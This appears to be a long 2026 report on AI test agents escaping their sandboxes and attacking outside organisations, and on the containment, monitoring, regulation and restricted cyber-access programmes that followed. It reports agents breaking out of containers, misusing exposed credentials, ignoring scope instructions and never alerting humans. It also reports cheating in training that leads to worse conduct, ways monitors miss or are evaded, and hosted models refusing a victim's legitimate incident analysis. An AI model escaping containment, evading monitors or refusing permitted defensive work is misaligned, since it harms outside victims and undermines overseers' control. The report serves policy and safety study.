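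METR runs similar evaluations. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own records had found no evidence of its agents hacking outsiders. This is only modest reassurance, because Anthropic's first search missed a case.

The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions they misbehaved and which safeguards were active. In Anthropic's case, a full investigation would also establish how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose and how many agents attacked real systems but failed to get in.

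## How containment was redesigned, and what regulators asked

The July incidents had different causes, but in each the operator depended too heavily on a single barrier. OpenAI relied on a shared package service, Anthropic relied on the settings of a supplier's environment, and AISI relied on the models to behave well. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". All three have since announced several layers of defence, so that an agent that gets past one still faces another.

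Multiple barriers help most when they fail independently. Suppose each of two barriers fails in one run out of 100 (an invented figure). If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in only one run out of 10,000. If both barriers depend on the same software, one flaw can open both, and the rate may stay close to one in 100. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean about three escapes in 30,000 runs, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July. Operators therefore also have to detect and stop escapes.

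### What is in place and what is promised

OpenAI lists its security remedies under the repeated heading "Changes made", but many were unfinished when it published its technical report on 26 August. For example, it had not finished restricting outbound access or developing a tool to halt tests quickly. The table separates finished measures from unfinished ones, based on the organisations' own descriptions from August 2026.

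| Layer | In place | Under way or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | OpenAI requires them for high-risk code; Anthropic has moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation | Anthropic is looking for remaining weaknesses |
| Two network barriers | OpenAI, for high-risk code | OpenAI is tightening limits across its research network |
| Shared services | OpenAI removed the agents' shared login in July | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services agents can still reach |
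| Justified internet access | Anthropic's default is no access; AISI now requires a reason | AISI is building finer controls into its ranges |
| Scope in the prompt | Anthropic and its outside evaluators | – |
| Solvable tasks | Anthropic and its outside evaluators | AISI is adding checks |
| Live monitoring | Anthropic's blocking monitor; OpenAI's monitors on tests of its leading models | AISI's live monitor; OpenAI's coverage of every model with tools |
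| Fast shutdown | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | OpenAI's tools for halting whole groups of tests |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic's conditions for testing unreleased models | Anthropic's rules for other partners who use Mythos 5 |

### From containers to virtual machines

OpenAI's agents worked in containers. A container keeps a program apart from others on the same machine, but they all share the core of one operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. An agent that takes over everything inside it would still have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the real computer.

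On 9 July two agents separately got out of their containers and took full control of the host machine. When one then tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got online only by going through the package service.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. That makes an escape like those on 9 July harder, but it would not on its own have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had already reached the internet through the package service a day earlier, and they could have done the same from a virtual machine with access to that service.

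The connection was open, so Anthropic's agents had not needed to break out. Anthropic's move to stronger isolation is more a response to OpenAI's incident than to its own.

### Network barriers and the services behind them

OpenAI has put one network barrier around each high-risk sandbox and another around the cluster, the group of machines that run the sandboxes. Neither an agent nor a service it has taken over should be able to change these barriers. OpenAI wants an agent to have few or no ways out even if it controls an entire cluster.

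The shared services are a harder problem, because an agent that writes software needs packages and documentation. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk tests can still reach. It has also barred those tests from using the internet, directly or through another service. They can use at most a web cache, which stores copies of web pages.

Agents had also misused an earlier version of that cache. On 26 May, during unrelated research, they used it to reach Hugging Face, where they created content with users' logins they had found exposed online. They also set up a relay there that could pass on further requests. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July break-in. The cache was an approved route to the internet, so the agents did not have to get past a barrier to start using it.

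A cache can carry a message out if it fetches live pages, but not if it serves only saved ones. OpenAI will still allow live fetching for other research, case by case. The May episode happened during ordinary research of that kind, so the new rules may leave some of the risk in work where people look for it less.

Anthropic's simpler rule is that, by default, a cyber test's only outside connection leads to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them. Somebody must verify this before every evaluation. That check takes little effort and should have caught the open connection behind all four of Anthropic's incidents.

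### Realism against containment

AISI had deliberately opened its internet connection, so a check would have found nothing wrong. Human attackers download tools, read documentation and search for leaked passwords. An agent that can't do these things may look weaker in a test than it would be in a criminal's hands, and a developer who relied on the result might release the model with too few safeguards. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

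AISI no longer allows internet access by default, and staff must justify it. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. These controls could let an agent download a program without letting it open an account or send a message. That distinction fits the July incident, in which the agents had internet access to fetch tools, but their worst actions involved posting, uploading and writing to people.

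The Institute's later test on Zero Energy suggests that evaluators can learn a lot offline. GPT-6.2 Astra took over that network in all 12 of its runs without internet access. An offline success is enough to show that a model can do the task, because access could only have made it easier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded if it could have searched the internet. Evaluators could reasonably test every model offline first and consider opening a connection only when a failure leaves an important question unanswered.

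They could also build an imitation internet, as Anthropic did for its replays, although an agent that suspects the imitation may behave differently.

Stopping a run when the agent leaves its scope also loses information. If AISI had done so in July, it would have cut short about a fifth of its Mythos 5 runs. Counting those runs as failures could understate the model's ability, while discarding them could distort the score in either direction. AISI could repeat the lost runs, which seems a small burden compared with letting an agent interfere with a stranger's software project.

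For tests that need a connection, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. AISI adds that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to leave its boundaries alone.

### Clear instructions and solvable tasks

Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also wants evaluators to write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody's mistake leaves the agent with a working connection. An agent that has read only the description may conclude that the internet it sees is fake, as Mythos 5 did.

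Instructions are easy to add and stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays, but OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored them. A written scope reduces the number of agents that test the other layers of containment, but it can't replace those layers.

Impossible tasks played a part at all three organisations. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge can be solved, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. OpenAI's plan has no equivalent step for its evaluations, although the posts on its agents' message board were mostly about tasks that no model had solved.

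If OpenAI dropped all the unsolved tasks, it might lose the ones that would reveal an improvement in the next model. AISI would have a similar difficulty with Zero Energy, which has no intended route. For tests like these, a working way to give up may be more useful than proof that a solution exists. Anthropic's August conditions do not include a way to give up, though its September replays showed how much one helped.

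### Watching a run

Anthropic has built a monitor for its internal cyber tests that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a misuse classifier, it does not block hacking within the exercise.

Anthropic built a modified version for training, designed to avoid encouraging evasion. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid the flag while continuing the behaviour.

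In September Anthropic reported that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Separate monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 case but caught the other incidents. Anthropic tested both sets on incidents it already knew about, so the live monitors' success is encouraging but does not show how well they would catch new ones.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover its leading models during training and evaluations, and aims to cover every model that has tools. It is also adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. AISI, which had no monitor in July that could flag or block an action during a run, is introducing one.

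False alarms could make any of these systems unworkable. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story*, published by the think tank CEP, Küsters (2026) argues that finding a bad run in hindsight is much easier than raising a useful alert across millions of runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor reads a million runs, ten of which contain a serious attack. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary runs. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1 per cent are real.

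OpenAI's expanded system will face this problem on a large scale. Decoys should help, since an ordinary run is unlikely to set one off. In December 2026, AISI reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI's new rule for alerts is meant to prevent a repeat of 27 June, when staff let the ExploitGym test continue. The company's monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

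In June, staff asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping, and decided that it wasn't. Under the new rule, they have to ask only whether the alert is a mistake. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause.

Staff would also have acted sooner on 19 July. But two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious package was online. A pause can limit a long intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but only a monitor that blocks an action before it happens can prevent harm this fast.

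OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page, and on tools to stop every test of a given type at once. A new protocol will specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a test, isolate a system or allow work to resume.

### Sending agents to attack the sandbox

OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to AI red teams to check the environments that hold their AI attackers. OpenAI recommends that organisations use these red teams continuously to try to break their own most important security rules, such as a rule that no test machine may reach the internet. Testing needs to be continuous because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can together open a gap. OpenAI began with assessments by its existing security teams and was still developing the continuous version in August.

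Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model under test attack its own sandbox before the real evaluation. The model first checks the configuration for mistakes, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally the sandbox is inside another one.

Using the same model tests the sandbox against an attacker as strong as the one it must hold. But evaluators need many attempts before a lack of escapes is strong evidence that the sandbox is secure. If a model fails to escape 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, and 10,000 runs at that rate would produce about 100 escapes. A model told to escape probably tries harder than one working on a puzzle, so the actual number of escapes should be lower, though OpenAI's agents tried very hard without being told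 to.

The method also relies on the model to report what it finds. In July, hardly any of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a human, and none tried, so the close supervision and the outer sandbox are necessary.

### Conditions for outside evaluators

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by one supplier. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the rules on isolation, advance checks, scope and live monitoring. It resumed outside cyber tests on those terms and follows the same rules internally. In July Anthropic also promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers, but its August rules do not describe an inspection, so their effectiveness depends heavily on whether evaluators follow them.

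Anthropic says it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security drive that began in early April. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the move as one of the changes that followed the incidents. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but the drive missed evaluations, especially outside ones. A company can work hard to protect its own systems and still overlook the danger its tests pose to other people.

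The conditions also give a developer some control over the people who check its models. A rule against internet access protects the public, but it limits what an independent evaluator can find out, and the developer decides whether to make an exception. This matters more for a government institute than for a hired supplier, since the institute's results are useful largely because the developer does not control them.

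### Changes to training

Containment limits what a badly behaved agent can do. Both companies are also trying to train models that behave better when containment fails.

OpenAI says it is adding training material on the harm that unauthorised access causes, and rewarding honesty about failures. Further training should make agents more resistant to messages from unverified sources, such as those on the message board that drew hundreds of agents into the July attack. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening during training. Depending on how serious the behaviour is, staff will contain the model at once, correct it during the run or fix the problem before the next run. The company will extend alignment tests to models it uses only internally, like the one that led the attack.

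Anthropic had started on this before July. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or easy ways to cheat. It reinstated those only after repairs. However, some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After the incidents, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

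To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside organisations. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not go nearly as far. This is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's released models are safe, because Mythos 5 did serious harm in most runs of a different simulation that Anthropic reported a month later.

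### How many more cases?

Agents also crossed boundaries outside the best-known incidents. Besides the activity on 26 May, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had used an exposed Hugging Face login on 13 May to look for a missing file. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found that its models had used several faulty sandbox settings, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

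Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also mentions an OpenAI case involving access to a Medicare portal in Australia. The article summarises a Euronews report in which independent experts who advise the European Commission warn that many incidents may go unreported.

Nobody can work out a reliable total from these disclosures, because the companies searched different sets of records, often with AI tools that can miss things, and chose which findings to publish. An organisation may also report few or no incidents because it searched poorly or not at all.

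### What the European Commission asked

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She also said that month that the existing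 rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The question about every case is the most valuable because it should cover incidents the companies chose not to publish, although a company could answer truthfully and still omit cases it has not detected.

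The panel in that title consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, and it contributed some of the questions. The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk as a member. He was one of the outside investigators of OpenAI's incident, so at least one adviser has seen the agents' records.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the law.

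Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03).

### Does the exemption for research apply?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Article 55 requires providers of models already on the market to report serious incidents. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, and calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests take place before release.

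Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, goes further. According to Bot Mutiny, he told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, since a research exemption should not protect a company from the consequences of an accident outside the laboratory. It is a weaker answer to the legal objection, because a harmful escape is not obviously the same as putting a product into service.

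OpenAI's case also fits the official's test better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked a company that has customers in the EU. Anthropic's agents used a connection that was already open, and it is unclear whether any of the organisations they entered is in the EU. Stanciuc writes that agents at both companies "broke out", which omits a difference that could matter in a legal case.

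The Commission may have a stronger argument that does not depend on calling the incidents an "escape". Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so an exemption for testing before release fits poorly. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers would probably contest that too, but it concerns the company's own precautions, so the Commission would not have to show that an agent entered the market by breaking into somebody else's servers.

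### Cases in the United States

Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. The agency had confirmed two weeks earlier that it was investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A court may have to consider how a law written for human intruders applies to a company whose agents broke in without being told to.

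### Who should investigate?

A regulator deciding whether to impose a fine may not find out why an accident happened. METR has called for independent investigations that establish the root causes of such incidents. The first outside investigation at OpenAI fell short of this because the company limited the investigation's scope.

Küsters suggests aviation as a model. Independent accident investigators examine crashes during test flights as well as ordinary ones, so they can investigate an aircraft's failures before it goes on sale. An equivalent body for AI would need the power to obtain complete records, including training records, without the company's permission. Companies would also have to report incidents during testing so that the body knew what to investigate. Küsters proposes that the Commission create a reporting route through its guidance, its code of practice for AI developers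 or a separate mechanism.

Anthropic and AISI published detailed accounts within days or weeks of discovering their incidents. Under compulsory reporting, however, a company that expects a fine may write less and consult more lawyers. Aviation investigators reduce this problem by looking for causes and leaving blame to others. The AI Office would find that separation difficult because it decides whether to pursue fines. It may also lack the staff. According to The Next Web, the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the office's powers took effect.

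## Who may use an AI model with its cyber safeguards lowered

A red team needs a model that will attack, so a developer that wants to help defenders has to lower some safeguards for some users. Containment protects outsiders if an agent strays during a test, but keeping the model from people who would misuse it requires control over access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both set up programmes that give approved users a less restricted model.

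### Why a filter can't tell a defender from an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code or to attack somebody who runs it, and the wording can be the same either way. A misuse classifier analyses only the text, which can't prove that the system's owner has agreed to a test, because a criminal can also claim to have permission.

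Developers therefore combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse some requests and use separate classifiers to block others. They use identity checks to decide which users get looser classifiers or a model that refuses less, and they monitor for misuse by people who passed the checks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, under different safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests with every safeguard on, and 2.0 per cent with the outer filters removed for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95 per cent.

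Removing the filters made almost no difference in this test because the model still refused on its own. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so the filters may matter more in everyday defensive work, but OpenAI gives no figure for that. The security of approved accounts is important because a thief who got into one could also expect a completion rate of about 95 per cent.

### Project Glasswing

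When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits without human guidance. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses, and it expected similar models to spread soon, so it gave the model to selected defenders first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this approach differential access.

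Eleven companies and foundations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

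One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tools had missed despite testing the faulty line five million times. Maintainers have patched both. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

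By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That averages about 200 per partner. The announcement does not give the number of flaws repaired, and it describes checking, reporting and patching as the new bottleneck. Some repairs did not need the restricted model. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.8, had helped users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

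### From 50 partners to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards were strong but imprecise, blocking cyber work that could serve either attack or defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would also block some legitimate security work. Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners,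 stayed restricted.

Even vetted partners, including hospitals and power companies that depend on the model, can lose access suddenly without having done anything wrong. In June the US government suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export control directive. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to the release history in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

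In August Anthropic began to offer results from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of a security product might receive a suggested patch or an alert, but could not ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Claude Security also began to use Mythos 5 to scan customers' code. Providing only results is much safer than giving direct access, but a detailed list of flaws in widely used open-source code would still help an attacker. Safety therefore depends partly on checking whose code a customer submits.

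Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of direct access, for which security professionals have been able to apply since 6 October. The middle tier, Red Team Access, adopts several practices from ordinary penetration testing. An in-house red team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers. Applicants also attest that they carry out background checks and control outbound connections.

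Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a separate approval, because the standard one covers only a company's own systems.

### Was Mythos Preview really a leap?

Anthropic had justified the restriction by citing a leap in the model's ability both to find flaws and to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found much clearer evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

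Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, including ExploitGym and AISI's ranges, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, but both lie above zero, which suggests that both models are ahead of the trend.

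Epoch AI explains that sceptics who argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good were often looking at tests of an early Mythos Preview checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 and weaker than the version Glasswing partners received. Several older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

There was no comparable test for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending had risen too. Split equally, the $100 million in credits would have given each of the first 50 partners $2 million. By comparison, AISI found a serious, previously unknown flaw in its own cloud platform for less than £150 in model fees. Older models with Glasswing's budget might have found many of the same flaws.

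The best evidence for that view comes from curl, heavily audited open-source software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and it may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That could still save a lot of staff time.

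If public models can already find most flaws, an organisation outside Glasswing can search its own code without special access. It mainly lacks a model that will build a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real but is also what an attacker most wants.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and aimed it at a wider group. When OpenAI added tiers in April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider access with Anthropic's release to about 40 organisations.

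OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differed by access level in May. A user asked for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a tool to detect the flaw instead. The same model wrote the exploit for an approved user, but refused to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack, after testing it on a practice copy. The request contained no proof that the user owned the target, so the main safeguard was OpenAI's earlier vetting of the user.

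In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table compares them with Anthropic's tiers as they stood in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | 75 users |
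| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | 25 users; reviewed with the US government |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Normal safeguards on the newest models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

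Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid account and a physical security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI withdraws access from anyone who turns these protections off. After a technical fault in its own process, OpenAI had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue and ask them to verify again.

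OpenAI's safeguards still block approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems, among other things, according to its May announcement. The company also monitors use and makes applicants attest that their work is legitimate, but it publishes little about what it monitors for. It "strongly" encourages an automatic review of an agent's risky actions before they happen, but does not require one. That seems too lenient after July, since OpenAI found that such a review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face attack.

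Independent researchers have no regular way to use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest and strongest model, with fewer refusals. OpenAI keeps normal safeguards on the model for Daybreak Blue users, and individuals can't normally apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its Mythos models in its lowest tier.

The Next Web's more basic criticism is that OpenAI's safety framework rates models by capability and does not cover who gets them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated "High", although Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the advanced requests and Cyber completed 95 per cent. For someone who wants to misuse a model, that difference in compliance could matter more than a modest difference in capability.

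### How outsiders reached Mythos

Glasswing's restriction failed on its first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, writes that a handful of people in a private online chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was using information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported this about two weeks later.

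The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Monitoring that looks only for suspicious security requests would probably miss such users. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

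David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His general point is sound, and Anthropic's later limits of 75 and 25 users address the same risk. But this leak came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, not a Glasswing partner, so stricter rules for partners would not have stopped it. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the group got in.

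### How a filter locked out the victim

In July, the safeguards failed in the opposite way by blocking a defender's work. Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of real attack material to hosted models to analyse the intrusion by OpenAI's test agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the material. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

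Hugging Face complained that no usage policy bound the attacker, while its own investigators were blocked from using AI models. It did not yet know that OpenAI had switched off the attacking agents' misuse classifiers for a test, so they had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face tried to use.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Defenders could instead get approval for a hosted model in advance, and OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to SecurityBrief UK. A company that waited until the first alert to apply could get its answer as the attack was ending. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, and the agents were active in Hugging Face's systems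 for about 58 hours.

A small company may not have the computers to run a large open-weight model, and hosted models can still refuse requests from approved users. Emergency access for victims of an attack in progress would help, but criminals would try to use it too.

### Restricted, broad or open access?

Supporters of restricted release want to give defenders time. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models in Mythos's class within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. If a maintainer repairs a flaw in Firefox or Linux before then, the update protects everyone who installs it. This is a strong reason to give a new model first to the people who maintain widely used software.

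But a head start is only useful if people finish the repairs. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations warn that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers with AI exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. The warning supports giving defenders a head start, but it also suggests that a few months may be too short.

Shared patches also don't fix an organisation's own mistakes, such as the ones behind the five-step route through AISI's cloud platform. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, just over 200 companies and governments had Mythos Preview, or about one for every thousand that would need it. Axios reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Large companies can usually lobby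 better than small ones, which Lindner expects to suffer most from AI attacks.

OpenAI has argued most openly for broad access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and Epoch AI's findings on exploits do not support his claim. OpenAI also became more cautious as its own models improved. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because of the hacking abilities it found in safety tests.

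The main objection to broad access is that every new user is another possible source of leaks. Both companies now try to reduce that risk by working through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes approved security firms using the models on a customer's behalf, within an agreed scope, without giving the customer access. A small company could get a red team test this way, but it would still have to pay, so the arrangement helps organisations that lack approval more than those that lack money.

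Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can work. In July, AISI put the best of them only four to seven months behind closed models, and Kimi K3 later completed one of AISI's simulated company networks. A full-length run on a cyber range also cost less with an open-weight model, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, a little over half the price of Claude Opus 4.6. But restricting open-weight models would hurt defenders, since Hugging Face relied on one when the closed models refused to help.

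AISI warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did so fairly quickly, roughly matching the six-month-old Mythos 5 in December. Anthropic's June forecast was therefore about right, at least for one competitor.

A six-month delay before an equivalent open-weight model appears helps defenders, and each new closed model can give them another such delay. However, most of the benefit goes to those who get access early, while everyone faces the risk once the open-weight model is out. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for eight months before AISI published its result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas an independent researcher who had to wait for Anthropic's October tiers had nine weeks.
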